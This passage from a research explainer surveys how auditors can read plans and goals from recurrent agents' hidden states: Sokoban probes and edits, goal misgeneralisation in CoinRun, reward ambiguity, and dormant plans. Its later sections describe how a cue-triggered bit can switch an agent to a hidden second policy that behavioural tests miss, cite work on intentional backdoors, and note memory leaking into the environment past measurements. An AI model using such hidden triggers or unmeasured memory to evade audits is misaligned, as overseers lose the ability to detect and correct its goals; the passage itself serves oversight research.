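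These levels were simple, and the researchers edited several squares and renewed the edits on the short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on a DRC(3,3) agent of their own. They used standard levels from the hardest set and edited only one square, with the smallest change that raises the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

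The vector p holds the probe's weights for that direction. The box probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, but it was less effective for changing behaviour. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success with any one of the three alternative directions counted. For edits to the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

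The agent's own path seemed to almost fully determine its behavior in one experiment and to have almost no effect in the other. This is probably because the experiments used different levels as well as different edits. On an ordinary board, the agent walks mostly to set up its next push, and the planned push overrides an edit to the walk.

The edits did not last either. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped writing a poor plan into the agent's state, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. If an auditor deletes a plan from a state like this, the plan will probably return, because the agent still sees the board that led to it.

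### Thinking time and pacing

The same study found that making the agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The gain was slightly smaller with more than 16 steps. On levels it solved only with this extra thinking time, the agent had put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. With more time, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate before the agent made a push it could not undo.

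The agent also sometimes gains this computing time on its own by walking in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. They suspected that training favours the circling because each step gives the agent three more ticks of computation.

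Several experiments support the idea that the agent moves in cycles to gain time to plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of still steps, the agent's next 30 moves matched those it had made after the cycle in at least 60% of levels. On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse when a cycle began than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 of 51% against 68%), and it improved faster during the cycle. The researchers also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of the circling with standing still, while the total number of idle steps stayed roughly constant. A minority of cycles may still be accidents.

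The circling mainly serves to change the agent's hidden state, but an overseer who saw only the moves might mistake it for indecision or a fault. The agent shows little sign of representing the circling itself. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored an F1 of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The circling is perhaps closer to a habit that training has reinforced than to a step in the plan.

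### From first squares to a finished route

A probe shows that the information is present but not how it got there. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 96 channels (32 per layer) of the same DRC(3,3) agent by hand and found that many can be read without a probe.

| Kind of channel | What a strong value at a square indicates | Number |
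|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

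The researchers call the first three kinds path channels, and there are 59 of them. Because each path channel has a plain meaning, the researchers could inspect the weights between channels and see how a route forms.

A single row of squares shows the main idea. Let r(x) be the value of a "push right" channel at square x. Leaving out the gates and the other directions, one tick does roughly this:

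r′(x) = r(x) + a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1) + e(x)

The weights a and b are positive, and e(x) is what the picture of the board contributes. Suppose a box is on square 2 and a target is on square 6. The route starts from both ends. The contribution e is positive on square 2, where the box is, and on square 5, where the last push must start.

At the next tick, the a term copies the value on square 2 forwards to square 3, and the b term copies the value on square 5 back to square 4. The two pieces now meet, so the channel holds a complete route of four pushes to the right. Other weights pass a value from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These weights are weaker than the ones for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

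Copying would also extend the route onto the target square and the square behind the box, but negative contributions from the picture and the entity channels cancel it there and at walls. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, including where a push leads and which pushes are impossible, although the agent was never explicitly trained to learn one.

The same weights can remove a bad route. If square 4 is a wall, its value becomes negative, and the b term carries the negative value back to square 3 and then to square 2. The part of the plan that leads from the box into the wall weakens, and another route can take its place. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative square, and forced the negative value to be positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels that hold distant moves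 and in 48.9% of cases in channels that hold imminent moves. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the channels for imminent moves.

One of those uses is choosing between routes. The channels for imminent moves in different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one disappeared within about two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

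Channels for distant moves, roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, are not part of this competition. They are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second crossing until the first box has passed, and the value then moves into a short-term channel. While stored in the long-term channel, the value fits the description of a dormant plan because it affects only a later push.

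The route for the boxes then shapes the route for the agent, and the next-action channels pick out the first move. Editing the next-action channels changed the agent's move as intended in about 99% of cases. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent-movement channels in 53.2%. The researchers note that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which fits the earlier study's weak results for the agent's own path.

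The account also suggested a way to help the agent on larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before reaching their end. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas it had previously failed on those larger than 15 by 15. The researchers also found path channels, extension weights and mutual suppression in four more networks they had trained independently.

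### The value that the first search missed

The competition between routes bears on whether the agent searches, which the 2024 study left open. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. To show that the agent does this, they looked for a number in its state for the value of each candidate plan.

A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's overall estimate of future reward. A probe that received only averages over the board did nearly as well, and the researchers concluded that both were probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes for single squares did worse, and their output showed no pattern that looked like values of separate plans. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by evaluating separate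 plans.

The path-channel study found that rival routes do exist side by side in the agent's state, and that the strength of their values decides between them. The values therefore work somewhat like a score for each move, but they include no penalty for length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. In one test, the researchers started the agent with two unfinished routes already in its state, one of 13 steps and one of 7, both two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter one. What this implies about the agent's goal is a separate question. The first search had looked for a value in a form that this network doesn't use, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have reported that the agent does not compare plans.

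### Removing what the channels carry

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the agent depends on carrying a channel's contents from one step to the next, which reading and editing the channel does not show. They set the old values of chosen channels to zero and had the network recompute them from the observation. These channels could still take part in the current computation but could not keep a plan over several steps.

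On medium-difficulty levels, removing the carried values of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as removing the carried values of the 37 other channels. This is good evidence that the agent relies on plans it worked out earlier.

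Neither group of channels accounts for everything. The 10.5% loss shows that the 37 channels outside the plan, as the researchers describe it, also carry something useful. These include the channels for the next action and for targets, as well as the 21 without a label, and the experiment does not separate their contributions.

The agent also kept part of its ability without the carried plan, probably in part because three layers and three ticks give it nine rounds of computation per move, enough to rebuild some routes. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet on the same game. A ResNet has many layers but no hidden state, so it computes everything afresh at each step. Their probe still predicted future box directions from its internal activity with an F1 of 84.5%, nearly the score for the recurrent agent. The ResNet solved 59% of the medium levels, against 77% for DRC(3,3).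 Clearing the hidden state therefore cannot guarantee that an agent has no plan, because an agent that can see everything the plan depends on may make it again.

### Why this plan was easy to read

In the one-row equation, r(x) is both part of the current plan and the input from which the next tick computes a better one, so an auditor could not assign storing the plan and improving it to different channels. Researchers could still read the plan from the values at any tick, including rival routes that the agent would later drop. The Sokoban results therefore count against the premise that an auditor has to separate memory from computation before finding a plan in a state.

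But they count against it only in favourable conditions. Bush and colleagues knew the rules and could guess which two concepts to look for. The automatic method that found path channels in the four other networks also relied on knowing the concepts, since it tested how well each channel predicted moves in a given direction. Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which need no concept in advance. They break the activity at a square into a larger set of rarely active features. Single channels already showed the features that the researchers could interpret, usually more clearly. The researchers also still had to recognise each feature by eye, which is much easier for "the agent will move up" than for an aim that nobody has thought of.

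The layout of the state helped at least as much. A ConvLSTM's state has a place for every square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for a given square. Some channels were shifted by a square or two, but the researchers could correct for this. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* acknowledges that this layout makes the agent especially well suited to planning in a grid game. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a flat LSTM or another design may learn a different algorithm.

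Even this explanation has gaps. The agent sometimes works on one box, turns to a second and comes back to the first, and the researchers cannot say how it decides when to switch. A small change to an obstacle that seems irrelevant can change which route the agent takes. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden plan also cannot ignore the 21 unlabelled channels, more than a fifth of the total, just because nobody could find a pattern in them. The researchers consider these channels not very useful, and they may well be harmless.

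Sokoban also does not require the agent to remember facts from the past, so studying the agent's state cannot show what happens when a plan shares space with memories that the agent cannot recover by looking at the board again.

### Foraging agents: a less tidy comparison

The foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained do have to remember what they have seen. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and an agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it at a time. Food runs out and comes back, predators appear near food, and the layout changes with every episode. The agent's GRU state is a flat list of 512 numbers, none reserved for a particular part of the grid. A network without recurrence did much worse.

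The agents' choices suggest that they use what they remember. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the places where agents returned for food, assuming that the agent made each choice 50 steps before it ate. Agents favoured places they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and eaten less often, and they avoided places where they had met predators.

The evidence from inside the foraging agents' network is weaker than in Sokoban. It consists of decoding the agent's future position from its hidden state, which doesn't show that the agent represents a route. The decoder may be picking up a destination, or only the general direction the agent tends to go from where it is. The researchers did not edit the hidden state to see whether the agent would then head elsewhere. By the criteria of the Sokoban work, the foraging agents meet the prediction condition for one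 coarse quantity, but the causality condition remains untested.

The units that carried information about past positions overlapped with those for future positions, although the two groups separated more clearly at longer time spans. Switching off the units that carry information about the future would therefore risk damaging the agent's memory of where it has been, though the overlap does not by itself make the state inseparable. A Sokoban agent can recover from a similar mistake with some delay because it can still see the board, whereas a foraging agent that loses its memory of a distant lake has to find the lake again.

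## Goals, and why reading a plan does not settle them

A decoder may show that a foraging agent is heading for a lake long before it arrives. But water may not be the agent's goal, since the lake may be on the way to food or away from predators. An auditor who has read the plan still has to find out which outcome the agent chose it for, and where to look depends on where the goal is located.

### Three places where a goal can reside

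A goal can be fixed in the weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks, which carry nothing from one step to the next, on several video games. The agents still headed reliably for particular places, so the tendency to go there had to be in the weights. If a recurrent agent has a goal of this kind, a state reset removes its current plan, but the agent will form new plans for the same purpose. Reading the state may reveal a route or destination but not necessarily the goal, because the weights can turn a situation into a plan without the goal appearing in the state.

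An agent can also infer a goal from experience and hold it in its state. The maze agent of Duan and colleagues comes close, because only its hidden state can carry the target's location from one episode to the next. Resetting that state would make the agent search again, and a probe might read the location before the agent moves. But the state holds only part of the goal, because the tendency to approach targets is in the weights. A purer case would be a robot that is told "fetch the blue box" once and has to remember it, so that erasing its state would also erase the instruction.

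Finally, an agent can read its goal from instructions or surroundings at every step, as a language model does when each prompt tells it to reach a marked square. Erasing the internal state then has no lasting effect, because the next prompt supplies the goal again. A probe would mostly find a copy of the goal, which the auditor could read in the prompt. Probing is more useful when the agent's plans don't match the prompt, because the mismatch suggests that something else is influencing them.

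An auditor can tell these cases apart by changing one carrier at a time. If resetting the state changes the agent's destination while the prompt and surroundings stay the same, the state held at least part of the goal. If the destination changes with the prompt, the agent is reading the goal from the prompt. If neither change has any effect, the goal is most likely in the weights.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

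Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified a basic obstacle, which is that any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

Less trivial examples come from potential-based shaping. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for situations that end the task. Then change the reward r for moving from s to s′ as follows:

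r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a courier can reach a customer through the park or past a café. The reward for delivery is 10 through the park and 6 past the café, and γ is 0.9. Let the café have a potential of 20 and everything else zero.

| Route and reward | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, r | 0 | 10 | 9 |
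| Café, r | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Park, r′ | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Café, r′ | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 6 − 20 = −14 | 18 − 0.9 × 14 = 5.4 |

Under r′, going to the café gives an immediate reward of 18, but the park remains the better route because leaving the café reduces the reward by just enough to cancel the gain. An auditor who saw only the 18 might wrongly conclude that the courier's goal is to visit cafés. The same cancellation happens on any route, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. This leaves only −Φ of the starting point, which is the same for every route from there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that in general no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so.

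An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this ambiguity, since r and r′ recommend the same actions in every environment with the same discount factor. Other ambiguities matter more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains uncertain even with unlimited data. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer learns only which actions are best in each situation. The observer can then invent any value Ψ(s) for each situation and choose rewards so that

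average of r(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions. Any such rewards explain the behaviour perfectly.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goals, if it makes a mistake less often the more reward the mistake loses, and the observer knows the formula relating frequency to lost reward. Two ambiguities remain, which are shaping and moving reward between the possible results of the same action. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 8 and 0, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, the action is worth 4 under the first reward and 8 under the second.

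Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly may assign any average value to those actions. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if an agent's choices are random in a known way, observing its behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

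These results also apply to decoded plans. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A plan that correctly predicts an agent's moves could in principle be computed from its complete policy and the workings of the environment, so the plan can't narrow down the goal more than the policy does. Other contents of the agent's state might narrow it down further, such as routes the agent almost took, which are informative in the same way as mistakes.

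### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, one of the games Langosco and colleagues used, is the best-known example of training failing to distinguish two goals. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for a goal other than the one training rewarded.

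What these agents had learned is better described as "move right" than "reach the end". Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall behind the coin's usual position. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An auditor who looked for the goal in the critic would have identified it as the wall and wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

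More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make an agent collect coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why training may not rule out a wrong goal if pursuing it lowers reward in only a few training levels. Let α be the share of such levels, and let ε be how far below the best average score training may stop. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average, so training can accept that agent when α ≤ ε.

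Their remedy is to train on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralisation across every level training can reach. In practice, it helped but did not always work. In two of three maze games, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In one of these, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In the other, a regret-based method that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than ordinary training.

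An agent's goals also depend on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and most were then trained on a second target object. They then gave the agents choices between pairs of objects, many of them new. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, the agents still placed some value on features of the first target, even when those features were no longer part of the task. An agent's weights can therefore hold a preference that does not show in its current task.

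Language models can misgeneralise in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every question in the biased training set was option A, and the resulting models chose answers by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this behaviour, but unevenly.

### Looking for value in the hidden state

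If an auditor cannot determine an agent's goal from its behaviour, they might look for value directly in the hidden state. In the most relevant experiment, Leeftink and colleagues tested whether hidden states encode the value gradient, which describes how future cost changes with the situation. They used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a two-variable model that keeps oscillating unless it is controlled. The task was to bring it to rest while observing only one of the variables, a voltage.

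The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories and the correct value gradient at each point. They separately trained recurrent agents on the same task and ran them from the same starting points. They then used 80% of the trajectories to fit a linear formula that predicted the correct gradient from an agent's 64-number hidden state, and tested it on the rest. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the correct gradient that the formula explains.

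An agent that only tracks the situation would also score well, because the gradient depends on the situation. Leeftink and colleagues therefore fitted a linear formula to the true situation as well. They used its R² on the optimal trajectories, 0.870, as a ceiling for pure state tracking. The differences below use a ceiling recalculated for the situations each agent visited.

| Recurrent cell | R², reward only | Difference from ceiling | R², with direct supervision | Difference from ceiling |
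|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6, a state-space model, was clearly above the ceiling. The LSTM was well below it, and the others were close to it. Direct supervision penalized a cell when a linear formula could not recover the critic's estimate of the value gradient from the hidden state. This brought every cell except the LRU, another linear recurrence, clearly above the ceiling. The training objective therefore mattered more than the type of cell.

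Scoring above the ceiling is evidence of information related to value, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because the ceiling allows only linear formulas and the true gradient is a nonlinear function of the situation. A hidden state that contained several nonlinear functions of the situation could also beat the ceiling, even if it contained them for reasons unrelated to value. A low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal, since the goal may be in the weights or in a form that a linear formula misses.

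The experiment also started from a known goal. The researchers chose the costs and computed the correct gradients from them, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no correct gradients to check against. Even an exact gradient would combine what the agent values with what it estimates about its situation, as in the cart example. Shaping also changes the value of each situation by −Φ(s), so it generally changes the gradient without changing the best behaviour.

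Direct supervision could make states easier to audit, but it relies on the critic. In CoinRun, the critic's goal differed from the one the agent's behaviour followed. If that happened here, supervision might train the critic's mistaken goal into the state, and an auditor could read that goal clearly but still mispredict the agent.

### Behaviour, beliefs and plans in a grid world

Comparing several kinds of evidence about the same agent may work better than looking for one number that represents its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a marked square one move at a time, so its goal was in the prompt.

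The agent's behaviour mostly fitted that goal. On the smallest grids 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on a grid with no door. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with goals. If so, the agent's behaviour was partly due to an influence in the weights that the prompt did not mention.

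Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A nonlinear probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and linear probes did much worse. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but gave little detail about walls.

These maps could explain some of the agent's mistakes. On grids with few walls, 88% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 37% on the most maze-like grids. This suggests that the agent often pursued the right goal with a wrong map. However, the researchers trained the probe to predict the true grid, so errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the agent. Many matches on open grids could also be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal there. A conference poster by Arghal and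 colleagues reports that the maps explain more moves when several possible positions for the agent and goal are allowed, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as explained.

Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 40% of the time and all of the first four moves correctly 13% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 54% and 9%. Guessing would give 25% and 0.4%. The internal activity therefore contained some information about later moves, and reasoning seems to have increased the information about the next move while reducing the information about later ones. The researchers left testing for future work, so whether the decoded maps and plans cause the agent's behaviour is unknown.

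### From a decoded plan to a goal

Before inferring a goal from a decoded plan, an auditor has to show that the agent uses the plan. The Sokoban researchers did so by editing the plan and watching the agent's moves change. The grid-world study has not yet shown this.

The agent must also have selected the plan for its outcome, because a habit can produce a sequence of moves that is just as predictable. And the auditor has to identify what the selection favours. In Sokoban, the network's way of choosing between routes includes no penalty for length, even though "finish in as few steps as possible" looks like a reasonable guess at part of the goal.

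A plan may end at something that is only a means to another goal. When the grid-world agent walks to a key that opens a door, the key is a step towards the marked square. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and training had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A decoded plan to fetch the next key could look the same whether the agent needed the key or had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

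Even if the auditor has established all of this, the plan may fit more than one goal. Suppose two hospital robots take linen to the laundry every evening, and the charger stands beside the laundry door. One robot chooses its routes to deliver linen and the other to reach the charger. Their decoded plans are identical, and editing the plans has the same effect on both robots. If someone moves the charger to the other end of the corridor and both robots see it there, the first still plans a route to the laundry, while the second plans a route to the charger's new position. An auditor with access to the state could test for this difference before either robot moves, by showing each one altered camera images and decoding its new plan.

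Such a test separates only the goals the auditor thought to separate. The laundry may also be the warmest room, or the only one without people. With eight candidate goals, the auditor could find the robot's goal in three tests by placing four candidates at each end of the corridor, then repeatedly halving the group the robot chooses. But this works only if the robot has a single goal and that goal is on the list. Brown and Young's agents valued several features at once, and a robot like that could choose the end with the better combination.

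Memory can also make the two robots' goals hard to tell apart. If the charger-seeking robot's hidden state still encodes the old position after the charger is moved, the robot will keep driving to the laundry, exactly like the robot that delivers linen, until it sees the empty wall. The auditor has to know which charger position the hidden state encodes before counting the trip as evidence of the robot's goal.

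## Plans that wait and plans that outlast an episode

Two robots can behave identically all afternoon even though one has stored the charger's old position and the other its new one. They take different routes only when their batteries run low. Until then, the difference between their hidden states is a dormant plan, one that doesn't yet affect behavior. Many dormant plans last only a few steps, but some outlast an episode if something preserves them after it ends.

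### States that differ only later

Write h·u for the hidden state that an agent reaches when it starts from h and then receives the observations u. Two states h and h′ differ by a dormant plan if

g(h) = g(h′), but g(h·u) ≠ g(h′·u) for some sequence u that could follow both

The same u has to follow both states, because otherwise a difference in the new observations might explain the different actions. The length of the shortest u that leads to different actions is the number of steps the plan stays dormant. If the agent chooses at random, g gives the probability of each action, and the comparison is between those probabilities.

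This definition is broad enough to include a single remembered fact, if that fact will change what the agent does. It does not require a represented sequence of actions. The T-maze agent's bit, for example, is dormant all the way along the corridor, but the agent needs it to complete the task.

Suppose three delivery robots each find nobody at home at number 12 and take the parcel to the neighbour. The first was told to do so that morning. The second reads a note on the door and decides what to do on the spot. The third has weights that send it next door whenever nobody answers, at any address. Only the first carried a dormant plan. If, just before it reached the door, someone had replaced its hidden state with that of a robot that never received the instruction, it would have taken the parcel back to the depot. The same swap would not change what the other two do. An auditor who reads the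 hidden states at noon could find a plan only in the first robot, because the second has not made its plan yet and the third does not need one.

Even the first robot keeps only part of its plan in its state. Its weights must contain a way to turn the stored instruction into a delivery next door, and the state has to record only that the instruction applies.

### One bit can select a whole policy

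A dormant plan can therefore take up very little room. Suppose the weights contain two complete policies, π₀ and π₁, and the hidden state contains one bit b, which starts at 0:

bₜ = 1 if bₜ₋₁ = 1 or oₜ contains the cue, and 0 otherwise

aₜ = π₀(oₜ) if bₜ = 0, and π₁(oₜ) if bₜ = 1

Seeing the cue once switches the agent from π₀ to π₁ for good. If the two policies differ only on a few rare observations, the bit b has no effect on behaviour until one of those arrives, and behavioural tests that never include one cannot reveal it. Three bits could select among eight policies. The weights determine how much the policies differ, so the amount of information in the hidden state doesn't limit how much the behaviour can change. Clearing the state resets b to 0 but leaves π₁ in the weights.

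Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, trained recurrent policies whose behaviour changed lastingly after a brief cue.

### How much a task makes an agent remember

An auditor needs to know how much information a hidden state has to carry before judging whether it carries more. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, worked this out for agents that learn to imitate an expert. They measure memory by entropy, where H(X | Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify X once Y is known.

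The analysis starts with the present action. Two situations belong to the same class if the agent's observation is the same in both and the expert chooses each action with the same probability. These classes form the behavioural quotient, G. H(G | O) measures how much information the agent needs, beyond its present observation O, to act like the expert now. Suppose an object has one of 512 equally likely masses, and the expert uses one grip for the lighter half and another for the heavier half. Identifying the mass takes 9 bits, but choosing the grip takes only 1.

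A recurrent agent also has to keep what it will need later. Li and colleagues therefore compare whole histories, working backwards from the last step. Two histories are compatible if both end in the same observation, the expert then acts the same way, and the histories stay compatible after every action and observation that could follow both. Incompatible histories that end in the same observation must leave the agent in different hidden states. If the expert's actions after these histories differ only at a later step, the task itself requires a dormant plan.

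Write Γ for the class of compatible histories that the present one belongs to. The memory that a recurrent agent needs is H(Γ | O), and the part of it that serves only later actions is

anticipatory memory = H(Γ | O) − H(G | O)

Li and colleagues prove that no agent can copy the expert perfectly with less than H(Γ | O), and that a single agent can reach this minimum at every step. If two histories leave such an agent with the same observation and hidden state, it acts the same way after both, and any shared continuation leaves it in the same hidden state. Induction backwards from the last step shows that the two histories must be compatible, so the state must differ between classes of Γ that share an observation. No further information is needed, because the current class, the action and the new observation together determine the next class.

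Comparing only shared futures matters because the agent may observe the information again. If a screen will show a slot number just before the robot needs it, the robot can forget the number until then.

The proof also requires compatibility to be transitive, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose histories 1 and 3 share a future in which the expert acts differently, while history 2 shares no future with either. History 2 is then compatible with both, but 1 and 3 are incompatible. The best agent merges history 2 with either 1 or 3, which takes 0.92 bits if the three histories are equally likely. Li and colleagues can find the minimum by exhaustive search in small cases, but the search quickly becomes impractical in larger ones.

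### Two cues, a wait, a grasp and a placement

In their main example, a simulated robot arm briefly sees two cues, one showing which side to grasp an object from and the other showing which slot to put it in. Each cue has two equally likely values. The arm then waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

| Stage | Bits needed for the present action | Bits the agent must carry | Anticipatory memory |
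|---|---|---|---|
| First wait | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing the grasp | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second wait | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing the slot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

During the first wait, the expert takes the same action whatever the cues were, so choosing that action requires no memory. The agent must still be in one of four states, one for each pair of cues. An auditor who looked only for information that affects the current action would find that the agent needs none, even though it is carrying the most information at this point.

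Li and colleagues trained agents that could carry information internally only through a code with 16 possible values. Most versions were trained with a small penalty on the information the code held. In one version, the agent also learned to predict the expert's upcoming grasp and placement. All 32 runs of that version kept the information the task required, averaging 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 bit afterwards.

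The codes could also leave out irrelevant facts. In another task, the object had up to 512 possible masses, but its mass never affected the expert's choices, and the code held at most 0.10 bits of information about it during the grasp. When the researchers trained agents to identify the mass as well, this reached 8.71 bits. The contents of a state therefore depend heavily on the training objective, even when the world and the visible task stay the same.

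If an agent copies the expert exactly and its code carries exactly H(Γ | O), the code has no room for an extra plan. This would help an auditor, but entropy is an average over the recorded runs. A bit that switches on in one run in 1,000 adds only about 0.011 bits to the entropy, which rounding would hide, and a bit whose cue never occurs in the recordings adds nothing.

### Memory outside the measured state

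A low reading can also mean that the memory is outside what was measured. Li and colleagues gave one agent a GRU state that persisted from step to step, but measured only a discrete code read out from that state. The code held 1.06 bits, while the task required 2. The unmeasured GRU state was carrying the history, so the low reading did not mean that the agent had managed with less memory.

Another agent stored its choice of slot in its posture. While it carried the object, the gap between its average gripper positions in runs bound for each of the two slots grew from 0.04 cm to 2.07 cm. The agent could then recover the choice by observing its own position. Measuring only the network's internal state would miss this memory, because it was stored in the environment.

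The surroundings can also carry information that nobody meant to store. In one task, the arm weighed an object, put it down and later had to act on its mass. A heavier load made the arm set the object down up to 11 mm further forward and slightly turned. A classifier that saw only observations from the waiting period identified the mass class 88.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. When Li and colleagues added a fixture that returned the object to its original place, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

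They also tested whether such leaks would show up in the measurements. They shifted the apparent height of the held object by up to 8 mm, depending on the slot it was meant for. At 8 mm, the average success rate rose from 0.59 to 0.96, so the leak made the agents look better. A warning rule chosen in advance was meant to catch correct placements made with too little information in the code, but it flagged only one of 96 runs because the codes had filled up with other content and their totals looked normal. Training a classifier on the observations is a more reliable check because it tests for the leak directly.

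### Long delays make waiting plans harder to learn

Training may fail to produce a dormant plan that a task requires. Li and colleagues tested this on a standard memory task, in which an agent sees a string of one to three bits, waits, and then repeats whichever bit it is asked for. The amount the agent must remember does not depend on how long it waits. The table gives the number of successful runs out of eight, first for agents trained only by imitation and then for agents that also learned to predict an expert action at a random later step.

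| Bits to keep | Wait of 10 steps | Wait of 30 steps | Wait of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, then 8 | 4, then 8 | 0, then 2 |
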